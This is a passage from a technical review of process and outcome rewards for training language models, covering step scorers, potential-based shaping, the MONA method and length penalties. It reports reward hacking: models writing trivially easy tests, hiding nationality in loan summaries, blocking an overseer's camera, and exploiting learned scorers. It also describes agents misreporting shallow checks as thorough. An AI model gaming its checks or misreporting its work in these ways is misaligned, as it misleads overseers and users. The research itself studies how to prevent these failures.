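If the task is twice as long and C stays the same, the learner needs eight times as many trajectories to keep this bound unchanged. The requirement grows polynomially with task length, rather than exponentially, which was the worry about outcome data.

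Errors at different steps don't cancel out in the data and then reappear in the totals for new policies. Suppose two routes lead into the same state and two lead out, and the data include all four combinations. If the estimated totals are right for all four, both routes in must have the same error, and both routes out must have the opposite error. The estimated total is then also right for any new policy that passes through this state.

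This argument works only if different trajectories pass through the same states. Consider a task with 20 steps and two actions at each, where the recorded policy chose at random and the new one always picks the first action. If the state is only the step number, C is 2. If the state includes everything the agent has done, C is 2^20, or about a million. The second case applies to a language model that produces text token by token, because its state is all the text so far. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage measure then offers no advantage over comparing whole trajectories. The result is more useful when the state doesn't need to include history, as when only a robot's current position matters.

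This finding doesn't involve hidden effort, because the trajectories already exist and no agent decides how hard to work in response to the reward scheme. Final results can give a learner nearly as much information as step scores and still be a more expensive way to motivate an agent.

### Why advantages work and Q-values can mislead

Developers often create step scores automatically by having a model finish the task many times from a given point and recording how well it does. They commonly turn these results into Q-values or advantages. The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following a reference policy. The advantage is the Q-value minus the expected total reward under the reference policy before the action is taken.

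Jia and colleagues show that these can lead to different behaviour. In their example, the agent first goes to b or c. At b it can earn 1 or 0, and at c it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The reference policy goes to b, and would make the worse choice at either b or c. The table compares the two routes when the agent makes the better choice at the second step.

| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
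|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent trained to maximise the sum of Q-values goes to c and loses a third of the possible reward, because the Q-values count the expected reward at c twice, once on the way there and again on arrival. Advantages subtract what was already expected, so each improvement counts once. The average sum of advantages under any policy equals that policy's average reward minus the reference policy's, so the policy with the highest average sum also has the highest average true reward.

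But the agent has to add up the advantages. If it took the action with the highest advantage at each step, it would go to c, where the first advantage is 1/2 instead of 0.

### Bonuses for progress

A simpler way to score steps is to give a bonus for progress, but a careless bonus can reward moving back and forth. Suppose an agent starts three squares from a goal and has 20 moves. Reaching the goal earns 5 and ends the task, and the developer adds 1 for every move towards it. The direct route earns 8. An agent that steps forwards and backwards for all 20 moves earns 10 without reaching the goal. The highest-scoring policy steps back and forth before reaching the goal on the 19th move, which earns 16.

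Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a remedy in 1999, called potential-based shaping. The developer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and rewards each move by the change in potential. Over a trajectory of n moves, the intermediate terms cancel:

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀.

If every ending has a potential of zero, this sum is −Φ₀ whatever the agent does. (With a discount factor γ, the bonus is γ times the new potential minus the old one, and the discounted sum cancels in the same way.) In the example, the potential could be the number of squares the agent has advanced. The agent gains 1 for each step forward and loses 1 for each step back, and when the task ends it gives back the bonus it has collected. Its total is 5 if it reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't, so going in circles earns nothing.

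Shaping completely separates the two purposes of step scores. It adds the same amount to every trajectory, so it gives a planner no new reason to work. In the two-step task described at the start, the agent would still give up after bad news if its rewards were shaped.

Scoring steps with a potential can still help a learner that looks only a short way ahead. In the earlier example, the developer could set the potentials of b and c to 1 and 2/3, the most the agent can earn from each. Even a learner that considers only the next score would then go to b. Advantages work similarly, with the reference policy's expected reward as the potential. Because that policy plays badly, its potentials for b and c are 0 and 1/2, which steer a short-sighted learner towards c. A poor potential doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make that policy harder to find.

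### When the best steps give the best result

*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) gives a general condition for step scores to be safe. At every point in the task, each action that maximises the total of future step scores must also maximise the expected final reward. This nearly restates the goal, but it makes clear what a developer has to check. The total of the scores can differ from the final reward, but a tie between a good action and a bad one for the highest total breaks the condition.

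A sensible-looking score for each step can lead an agent to gather too little information. Suppose an agent must say whether two hidden switches are in the same position. It gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.1 for each switch it reads, so it averages 0.5 by guessing and gets 0.8 by reading both. Now suppose each reading is scored by how much it raises the chance of a correct answer, minus 0.1. The first reading scores −0.1, because knowing one switch's position doesn't help the agent tell whether the two match, and the second scores 0.4. An agent trained only on the immediate score guesses without reading either switch. If training also credits the first reading with a fraction γ of the second one's score, reading becomes worthwhile once γ exceeds 0.25.

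Wu and colleagues found a similar change when they trained small models to buy noisy evidence before naming a hidden target. Models rewarded for the final answer behaved most like the best possible policy, while those given immediate step scores behaved most like a short-sighted rule that considers only the value of the next piece of evidence. As γ increased, the models shifted from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the best policy at a value between 0.5 and 0.7. The scores began to satisfy the condition in every test situation somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95, and raising γ further hardly changed the models' behaviour. The experiment supports the condition but doesn't show how often a learned evaluator would meet it, because the researchers wrote the scoring formulas by hand for a task with a known best policy.

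## Process and outcome rewards in trained language models

Researchers can score each step exactly in a small task whose best policy they know. For a proof or a coding job, they have to rely on human judges or on models that imitate them, and both make mistakes. Since 2022, several groups have tested training language models on such step scores instead of on final results alone.

### Right answers from wrong steps

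Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) published the first full comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths problems in two main ways. In outcome training, the model wrote many solutions to each problem and learned from those that reached the right answer, regardless of the steps. In process training, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people.

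At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a scorer (a second model that rates solutions) picked one. An outcome scorer learns to predict whether a solution will reach the right answer, while a step scorer learns from people's judgements of each step. Human raters then looked for wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers.

| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
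|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on an outcome scorer | Outcome scorer | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on a step scorer | Step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |

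Outcome training was nearly as good as process training at producing right answers, and it needed only a few tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds. But the solutions that reached those answers contained more wrong steps. In one problem about how many face masks someone uses in two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the correct total of 12. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake, so the figures in the last column are rough.

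The last two rows are surprisingly close, given that one scorer was trained without step labels. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome scorer's ratings matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was probably easier for the scorer than working out the answer. The researchers warn that this result may be specific to maths, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

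### Verifiers trained on labelled steps

About six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for step labels. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 such labels, while Lightman's team at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition maths problems. The team concentrated on wrong solutions that its current scorer rated highly. When the resulting step scorer chose among many solutions from a version of GPT-4, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote.

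The two scorers were trained on different solutions, so this comparison didn't isolate the effect of the type of label. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step scorer replaced the human labellers and every small scorer was trained on the same solutions. Scorers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. The results also suggest that a small number of step labels works about as well as a large number of outcome labels, which may explain why the earlier study found so little difference in final answers.

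This is good evidence about choosing between finished solutions, but Lightman and colleagues never trained the model that wrote them to score well. Their scoring method shows why that matters. They multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps, each rated 98% likely to be correct, scores 0.82. If the model adds five steps to check its work, also rated 98%, the score falls to 0.74. Used as a training reward, this score would discourage checking, while a sum of the step scores would encourage unnecessary steps.

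### DeepSeek's choice of outcome rewards

DeepSeek decided against learned scorers for reasoning tasks, as it explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the first version of the model, R1-Zero, it used fixed rules to check maths answers against the known solution and code against tests. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. The training algorithm then gave response i an advantage of

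A(i) = (r(i) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and applied it to every token in the response. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and the format is always right. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A wrong step in a correct response is reinforced as strongly as the step that solved the problem, and the algorithm relies on many such comparisons to tell them apart. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question.

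This crude signal was enough to raise R1-Zero's accuracy on a US maths competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses also grew longer, and it checked its work and changed approach more often. But the reward did not penalize length, so this result is weak evidence of whether outcome rewards would produce the same effort if longer responses earned less reward.

DeepSeek said it avoided learned scorers, whether of outcomes or of steps, because models found ways to exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining the scorers took a lot of computation. It also suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Its experience with general questions, where no rule can check the answer, supports the concern about exploitation. It used a learned scorer of human preferences for these questions, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps,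 because longer use risked reward hacking.

DeepSeek tried step scorers early in the project. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it dropped them partly because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

### Judging the steps of an agent

Both difficulties are worse for agents that use tools. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but opening a file may be useful, harmless or a waste of time. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that developers usually have to estimate the quality of such an action from the eventual result. It proposes replacing learned step scorers with program checks, such as whether a step's output has the declared type. A policy has less room to exploit such a check, but a pointless action can still pass by producing correctly formatted output. *VeriGate* (2026)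 also warns against using learned step scorers as the main reward, since a policy can exploit their quirks without reasoning any better.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to judge the steps of a solution well without step labels. The model reads a problem and someone else's attempt at it, reasons in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the attempt succeeded. The reward is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so the step marks never affect it directly. The idea is that a model that finds the real errors will predict the outcome better, so training will reinforce looking for them.

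The judges' maths training used only about 3,200 attempts. The table shows how accurately they located the first error before and after training. The maths score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors, while the agent score is plain accuracy.

| Judge | Maths | Agent tasks, average | Range of changes across four agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 → 77.7 | 42.5 → 45.0 | +0.8 to +6.0 |
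| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 → 85.2 | 43.7 → 49.1 | +0.8 to +7.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | – | 41.5 → 46.0 | −3.2 to +17.2 |

In maths, the small thinking model overtook GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored about 79 without special training. Most of the improvement depended on the written reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had a judge output only the labels, its maths score rose by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

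On agent tasks, the gains were smaller and much more uneven. Fan and colleagues explain that agents often fail because they leave out an action, gather too little evidence or explore unproductively, all of which can happen without a visibly invalid step. They also derive a lower bound on how much information about the steps the judge's reasoning must contain. The bound equals the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons, minus one term for its remaining errors and another for the uncertainty that would remain even if every step label were known.

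Suppose success and failure are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step labels determine the outcome, as they nearly do in maths, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If someone who knew all the labels would still be wrong about the outcome 10% of the time, this minimum drops to 0.06 bits, and if they would be wrong 20% of the time, it drops to zero.

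A judge that looks for errors in the steps an agent took can easily miss the steps it should have taken but didn't. This is a serious limitation for rewarding effort. An agent that runs one test when it should have run five hasn't taken a wrong step, and neither has one that gives up early and submits what it has.

Two other results suggest caution even in maths. As an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained, its predictions of outcomes kept improving, but its judgements of steps peaked and then got worse, apparently because it had found a shortcut. The thinking model became much better at finding errors, but its accuracy at picking the best of eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Fan and colleagues didn't train any agent on their judge's scores, so it isn't known how well the judge would withstand a policy learning to exploit it.

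### The safety argument for supervising process

Some researchers favour process supervision for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argue in *Supervise process, not outcomes* that people should be able to trust an AI system because they understand the steps it takes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the deployment plan, even though nobody had launched similar telescopes to see which ones survived. Under their proposal, the developer would break a task into steps that people understand and train the system on whether each step makes sense.

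They expect two benefits. The system could work on questions whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as the effects of a policy over decades. And because training wouldn't reward good-looking results, the system would have no reason to corrupt the measurement to get them. They concede that competition favors training on outcomes, since a developer can almost always improve a given metric by training the whole system on it. Systems trained this way have replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

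Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examines a related proposal by Holden Karnofsky in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He had first taken the appeal to be that people can see what the system is doing, and he was unconvinced, because a printed plan doesn't reveal the thinking that produced it. In Karnofsky's version, the AI can think unobserved for five hours before it proposes sending an email. The safety comes from how the training signal is produced. An auditor judges the proposed step without carrying it out, and training never adjusts the model according to what its actions later caused in the world. If an action happens to gain the system money or influence that would help it later, that later success can't reinforce the action. (Byrnes thinks Ought's own version depends more on limiting how much opaque computation goes into each step.)

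Byrnes agrees that this deals with one way a system might learn to seek power. But he expects audits to teach the model to write persuasive explanations, which could turn into disinformation where the auditor can't check them. He also thinks a capable model may come to care about long-term consequences anyway, because predicting them helps it predict what the auditor will approve of.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

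Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this idea into a training method and test it. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest total of immediate and expected later reward. MONA favours the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current state, r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to do things that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

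The simplest test of MONA is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can hack the task by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. Suppose the intended route takes 10 moves and the hack takes 25. The total reward is 0.90 for the intended route and 1.75 for the hack, so ordinary training teaches the agent the hack. Under MONA, an overseer who plans to push in one box sees no value in blocking the camera, so the agent gains nothing by starting the hack.

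Farquhar and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, each with two steps:

- In a coding task, the model first wrote tests and then a program. It scored well on the first step if the tests were correct, whether or not they covered the problem, and on the second if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that a bad program could pass. MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, thorough tests.
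- In a loan task, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

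Both methods used the same scores for both steps. Under ordinary training, the model still learned to exploit them, because training credited the first step with reward from the second. This supports Byrnes's reading that the protection came from not crediting a step with later reward, and that scoring each step wasn't enough.

The source of the forecast also matters. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of the loan summary with the loan decision of a second, fixed model that read the summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and the hack returned. Step scores calculated automatically from how well a model finishes the task similarly restore the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

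MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the coding task, the model could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected output. The developer therefore has to keep the steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

### The cost in capability

Byrnes expects process rewards to hurt performance badly once AI systems can work things out for themselves. Suppose an AI is designing an airplane and proposes emailing a supplier to ask at what temperature it tempers its bolts. That might be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell it from a thousand other sensible-sounding ones. Since the model is rewarded only for the auditor's opinion of its next step, it has no incentive to pick the useful question. Byrnes thinks actions that gather information would be affected most, because their value depends on what the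 agent plans to do with the answer. The auditor would also reject good moves it saw no reason for, like one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 that experts at first took for a mistake.

The experiments so far don't show such a loss in performance, but they involve steps that people can judge fairly easily. In the last row of the maths table, Uesato and colleagues chose each next step by its own score, without considering later ones, and final answers were about as accurate as with an outcome scorer. In MONA's coding task, the model's real performance improved. Farquhar and colleagues still expect some loss, and they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks developers could usually notice and correct. They see it as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

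A realistic overseer may also be much worse than the one in the grid task, whose forecasts came from a policy already known to be good. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced that overseer with a learned one. Two classifiers estimated how likely each action was to belong to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and Heath used the difference between the two estimates as the reward.

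| Training | Blocks the camera | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from the original experiment, which trained for about a million steps. Heath's runs had at most 3,072 steps, so the agent may not have had time to learn, and an agent that fails at nearly everything will rarely manage a hack. The classifiers also needed examples of the hack, whereas MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody has recognised. Heath's experiment shows how to test learned overseers but provides little evidence yet about how good they can be.

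### Effort under myopic training

Myopic training removes some of the reasons for poor effort described in earlier sections, including strategic delay, because the agent ignores later reward. In the two-period example where the task might not be feasible, an agent that looked ahead would pass up the first prize of 4 to try for the later prize of 6. A myopic agent doesn't consider the second prize when deciding on the first attempt, so prizes just above 4 and 6 are enough to induce both attempts. Myopic training also helps with long tasks that give reward only at the end, because the overseer's approval can reward useful work at the first step before the model has ever reached the last one.

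Approval can reward only the effort that the overseer can see. Suppose an agent has to check a file before submitting its work, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 from its reward. A thorough check takes 1 unit and raises the chance of success by 0.1, while a quick glance takes 0.2 units and doesn't change it. The agent reports either one as "checked the file", and the overseer, who values success at 30, gives an approval of 3 (0.1 × 30). The agent's net reward is then 2.8 for the glance and only 2 for the thorough check. If training instead gave 30 for eventual success and nothing for the report, the expected net reward would be 2 for the thorough check and −0.2 for the glance.

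In this example, myopic training makes the hidden-effort problem worse. The final result was the only evidence of whether the agent had checked, and MONA excludes it from the approval for the earlier step. Removing the penalty for effort wouldn't solve this, because the two actions would then earn the same approval and training wouldn't favor the thorough one.

The developer could give the overseer a fuller record of the agent's work, such as the commands it ran. The developer could also extend the agent's horizon by a few steps, so that a careless check lowers the reward when the work fails soon afterwards. In the grid task, though, a longer horizon also made the agent more likely to learn to block the camera.

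## Putting a price on reasoning length in training

DeepSeek didn't penalize length when it trained R1-Zero, and the model's responses grew longer as training went on. Long reasoning costs more to run and makes users wait, so a developer may add a length penalty to the reward. The penalty counts effort against the reward, which matters at every token because after each one the model can go on reasoning or stop and answer.

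### Charging for every answer or only for correct ones

Suppose the chance of a correct answer after l tokens is

p(l) = M(1 − e^(−kl)),

the same curve that Sreenivas and Larson fitted to the accuracy of small models. Here it describes a single question. M is the highest chance the model can reach, so it is low for a hard question, and k sets how fast the chance rises.

One option is to deduct g per token from every answer, right or wrong. The average reward is then p(l) − gl. One more token raises the chance of a correct answer by Mke^(−kl) and costs g, so the best length is

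l = (1/k) ln(Mk/g).

If Mk is below g, even the first token isn't worth its price, and the best length is zero.

The other option is to deduct g per token from correct answers only and give wrong answers zero. The average reward is then p(l)(1 − gl). Since M multiplies the whole expression, it has no effect on which length is best. That length solves

k(1 − gl) = g(e^(kl) − 1).

The table shows the best lengths when k is 0.001 and g is 0.0001.

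| Ceiling M | Penalty on all answers | Penalty on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,080 tokens, 70% correct | 2,180 tokens, 71% correct |
| 0.3 | 1,100 tokens, 20% correct | 2,180 tokens, 27% correct |
| 0.05 | 0 tokens, 0% correct | 2,180 tokens, 4% correct |

A penalty on all answers can therefore teach a model to give up on hard questions. Giving up is right if g correctly weighs a token against a correct answer, because 2,180 tokens would incur a penalty of 0.22 for a 4% chance of success. But a model that gives up in training never produces the rare successes it could learn from. The correct-only penalty keeps the model trying, but makes it use as many tokens on a nearly hopeless question as on an easy one. It still allows more tokens for questions that take longer, so if k is half as large, the best length rises to about 3,010 tokens.

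### When the model can tell that it has the answer

These formulas assume the model sets its reasoning length in advance. A model that reasons step by step may recognise a solution when it finds one, in which case it can instead follow a policy for deciding at each step whether to continue. Suppose the question is within the model's ability with probability M and, if it is, each token has probability k of completing the solution.

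With a penalty on all answers, the model should stop when it finds the solution, or give up when the chance that the question is within its ability falls to g/k, which is 10% here. If M is 0.8, it gives up after 3,580 tokens without a solution. It uses 1,490 tokens on average and gets 78% of such questions right, both better than the plan. If M is 0.05, it still never starts.

A correct-only penalty doesn't apply to failed searches, so training gives the model no incentive to abandon one before 10,000 tokens, the point at which even a correct answer earns no reward. The model uses 2,800 tokens on average if M is 0.8 and 9,550 if M is 0.05. The penalty therefore discourages needless checking of an answer the model already has, but not a long, unproductive search.

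### How group-relative training changes the price

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many later experiments on length also use. As described in the last section, GRPO calculates a response's advantage as its reward minus the average reward for its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The price of a token then depends on the other responses in the group. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, work this out for the correct-only penalty. If a share ρ of the responses is correct and the correct ones average L̄ tokens, a correct response of L tokens has an advantage, before the division, of

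(1 − ρ) − g(L − ρL̄).

They find two faults in this formula, the first of which is dilution of the length baseline. A correct response should be compared with the average correct length, L̄, but the formula compares it with ρL̄, which is shorter. Suppose two of eight responses are correct, with 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, and g is 0.0001. The comparison length is then 1,000 instead of 4,000, so the advantages are 0.55 and 0.35 instead of 0.85 and 0.65. The gap between the two is the same either way, so dilution mainly weakens the reward for being right.

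The second fault is that the penalty does not adjust for the difficulty of the question. A correct response of 9,000 tokens to a hard question earns only 0.1, little more than a wrong one, while a correct response of 1,000 tokens to an easy question earns 0.9. Peng and colleagues therefore argue that a fixed penalty per token is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones.

Their formula leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Dividing shifts the pressure to shorten responses from hard questions to easy ones. With the division, if only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65 at any length below 10,000 tokens. If all eight are correct, and four have 1,000 tokens and four have 1,200, the advantages are 1 and −1 however small g is.

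It also makes a penalty on all answers riskier. When every response in a group is wrong, the shortest ones get positive advantages, however small g is. At 2,000 tokens and a ceiling of 0.05, about 70% of groups of eight would contain no correct response. GRPO could therefore teach the model to give up even when the penalty is small enough that, under the formula for the best length, it should keep trying. Penalizing only correct answers avoids this, because groups with no correct response then produce no training signal.

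### Separating correctness from length

The remedy that Peng and colleagues propose, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates two advantages and subtracts a fraction of one from the other:

1. The accuracy advantage compares each response's correctness with the average of the others.
2. The length advantage compares correct responses only with each other, on a scale that limits the effect of extreme lengths. DDCA multiplies it by the share of responses that are correct, so length matters less on hard questions.

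In the example with two correct responses, the combined advantages are 0.88 and 0.83 at the lowest penalty strength that Peng and colleagues tested, so the model learns mostly that both responses were correct.

DDCA was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating R1. Each entry in the table gives accuracy and average tokens.

| Further training | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Average of four tests |
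|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2%, 1,683 | 21.9%, 12,158 | 65.0%, 6,612 |
| Correctness only | 85.1%, 1,921 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 68.1%, 6,061 |
| GRPO with a linear length penalty | 76.1%, 421 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 64.6%, 4,747 |
| DDCA | 85.0%, 1,211 | 26.5%, 9,616 | 68.5%, 4,908 |

DDCA used about a fifth fewer tokens than correctness-only training, with no loss of accuracy. On a second model, it cut tokens on grade-school problems by 60% without changing accuracy on them.

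The linear penalty was far too strong on the easiest test, where it removed three quarters of the tokens and lowered accuracy by five points. The mismatch argument predicts a different failure, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation would explain this one.

The tests of DDCA's parts also support its scaling by difficulty better than its separate comparison among correct responses. Without the scaling, accuracy on the competition problems fell back to 21.9%. Without the separate comparison, accuracy was 25.4% and responses were longer, although dilution should have made them shorter. The competition has only 30 problems, so differences of a point or two may be noise. When Peng and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, accuracy on these problems was between 23.1% and 24.9%, below their main result.

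### Overthinking and underthinking

A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after more reasoning has stopped improving its answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, measured this by cutting off the end of a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning and making it answer from what was left. They split the reasoning into segments at points where the model's prediction of the next token was uncertain, often at words like "wait" or "maybe". Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy on a standard maths test from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four saved 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

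Underthinking means dropping a promising approach too early. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jinyan Su and others, which found that the same models overthink easy questions and underthink hard ones.

Training for correctness alone explains overthinking quite well, since another check isn't penalized and might catch a mistake. It doesn't explain underthinking, because the model isn't rewarded for the effort it saves by giving up. With such training, underthinking is more likely to come from poor judgement about which approach is promising than from an attempt to save effort.

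Hard questions don't necessarily need more tokens. He et al. sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models and compared accuracy at different lengths. On questions that a model got right more than 75% of the time, or no more than 25% of the time, accuracy varied little with length. On the rest, accuracy was highest near the average length of a correct answer and lower for shorter and longer answers. This is a correlation, and a model may write more because it is already stuck. Still, the curve p(l) can't reproduce this pattern, because accuracy on that curve never falls as length increases.

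He and colleagues also trained models with a length penalty on all answers. On many questions that the model had answered correctly between a quarter and half of the time, accuracy improved as responses got shorter. But later in training, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses began to lengthen again, mainly because wrong answers grew. The penalty doesn't explain this growth, since it would encourage the model to give up sooner. He and colleagues suspect that continued pressure had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. Rewarding length instead produced longer responses, but much of the later growth seemed to be repetition.

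### Adjusting the price for each question

If neither a fixed length penalty nor difficulty is a good guide to length, the developer can compare the accuracy of the model's own shorter and longer answers. CARE, a method from He and colleagues, samples 16 answers to a question and sorts them by length. If the shorter half is more accurate, CARE subtracts each answer's length, as a fraction of the maximum, from its reward. If the longer half is more accurate, CARE adds that fraction instead, and if the halves are equally accurate, length has no effect. Since the fraction is never more than 1, a wrong answer can't get a higher reward than a right one.

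On Qwen3-4B, CARE raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 52.7% to 57.4% and cut tokens from 11,078 to 6,907. Most of the token reduction came from reinforcement learning itself, since training on correctness alone reached 54.8% with 7,767 tokens.

A single answer can decide which half is more accurate, so the signal is noisy. When He and colleagues recalculated the signal from a random eight of the 16 answers, its direction matched the original about three quarters of the time. CARE also puts no direct pressure on length for questions the model always gets right, where shortening would be safest.

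### Charging only for the surplus

Adaptive Entropy-Sparing, a method from Jiang and colleagues, penalizes only tokens beyond those a solution needs. It uses the shortest correct answer in a group of eight as a reference. In longer correct answers, it reduces the advantage of tokens beyond that length, but only where the model was especially unsure what to write next. It applies no penalty to wrong answers, so it gives the model no reason to give up.

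On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four maths tests rose from 74.1% to 75.2%, while tokens fell from 4,712 to 2,510. An earlier method with a uniform penalty used 2,895 tokens and reached 71.3%. The choice of which tokens to penalise also matters. When Jiang and colleagues penalised the same number of tokens at random, accuracy on one test was 88.5% instead of 91.7%.

The method's weak point is its use of the shortest correct answer as the reference. On a question that the model can barely solve, that answer may be a lucky guess, and the penalty would then fall on reasoning that the other answers needed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is less reliable for such questions.

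### Deciding whether to think at all

A model can also choose, with its first token, between reasoning and answering directly. In *AdaThinking-E*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used plain GRPO to train a model to answer questions about documents, and it soon answered every question directly, however hard. They blame the way GRPO averages over the tokens of a response. The token that chooses to think in a 20,000-token response gets a hundredth of the weight of the token that chooses not to think in a 200-token response. This can't be the whole explanation, because the averaging magnifies the penalty for a wrong direct answer as much as the reward for a right one. To fix the problem, they train the choice separately from the rest of the response, rewarding the choice token first for keeping both options open and later for settling on one.

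Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, modify GRPO in two ways. First, they give long responses more weight, with an extra boost for the choice token. Second, they protect correct long answers, because an ordinary length penalty can give a correct answer a negative advantage. Suppose six correct answers have 2,000 tokens each, a seventh correct answer has 5,000, and an eighth answer is wrong. With g at 0.0001, the seventh earns 0.5 while the average is 0.66, so training discourages it. Xu and colleagues avoid this by calculating advantages from correctness alone and then adding a small bonus to correct direct answers.

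Their 7-billion-parameter model learned to tell easy questions from hard ones before starting work:

| Test | Share answered directly | Accuracy | Accuracy if it always thinks | Accuracy if it never thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.6% | 92.4% | 90.6% | 75.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | 69.2% | 65.6% | 25.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6% | 64.6% | 59.3% | 20.2% |

Across the three tests, it used 43.9% fewer tokens than the model that always thinks. That model was trained only to imitate worked solutions, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from reinforcement learning rather than from choosing when to think.

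DDCA, CARE, Adaptive Entropy-Sparing and the method of Xu and colleagues all cut tokens by roughly a quarter to a half, though the savings aren't directly comparable because the starting models differ in size and verbosity. Average accuracy rose for every model except DDCA's second model, where it fell by 0.3 points. This suggests that much of the removed reasoning was unnecessary. The evidence comes from small models and mostly from maths, where a program can check the answer.

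### Control across turns

An agent that uses tools can waste effort within a turn, by thinking too long before it acts, and across turns, by repeating actions that make no progress. *T2PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses both during training, without an effort penalty in the reward. The method tracks how uncertain the model is about each next token. When this uncertainty stops changing, the method ends the thinking and makes the model act. If a whole turn shows almost the same uncertainty as the one before, the method discards it and has the model try again.

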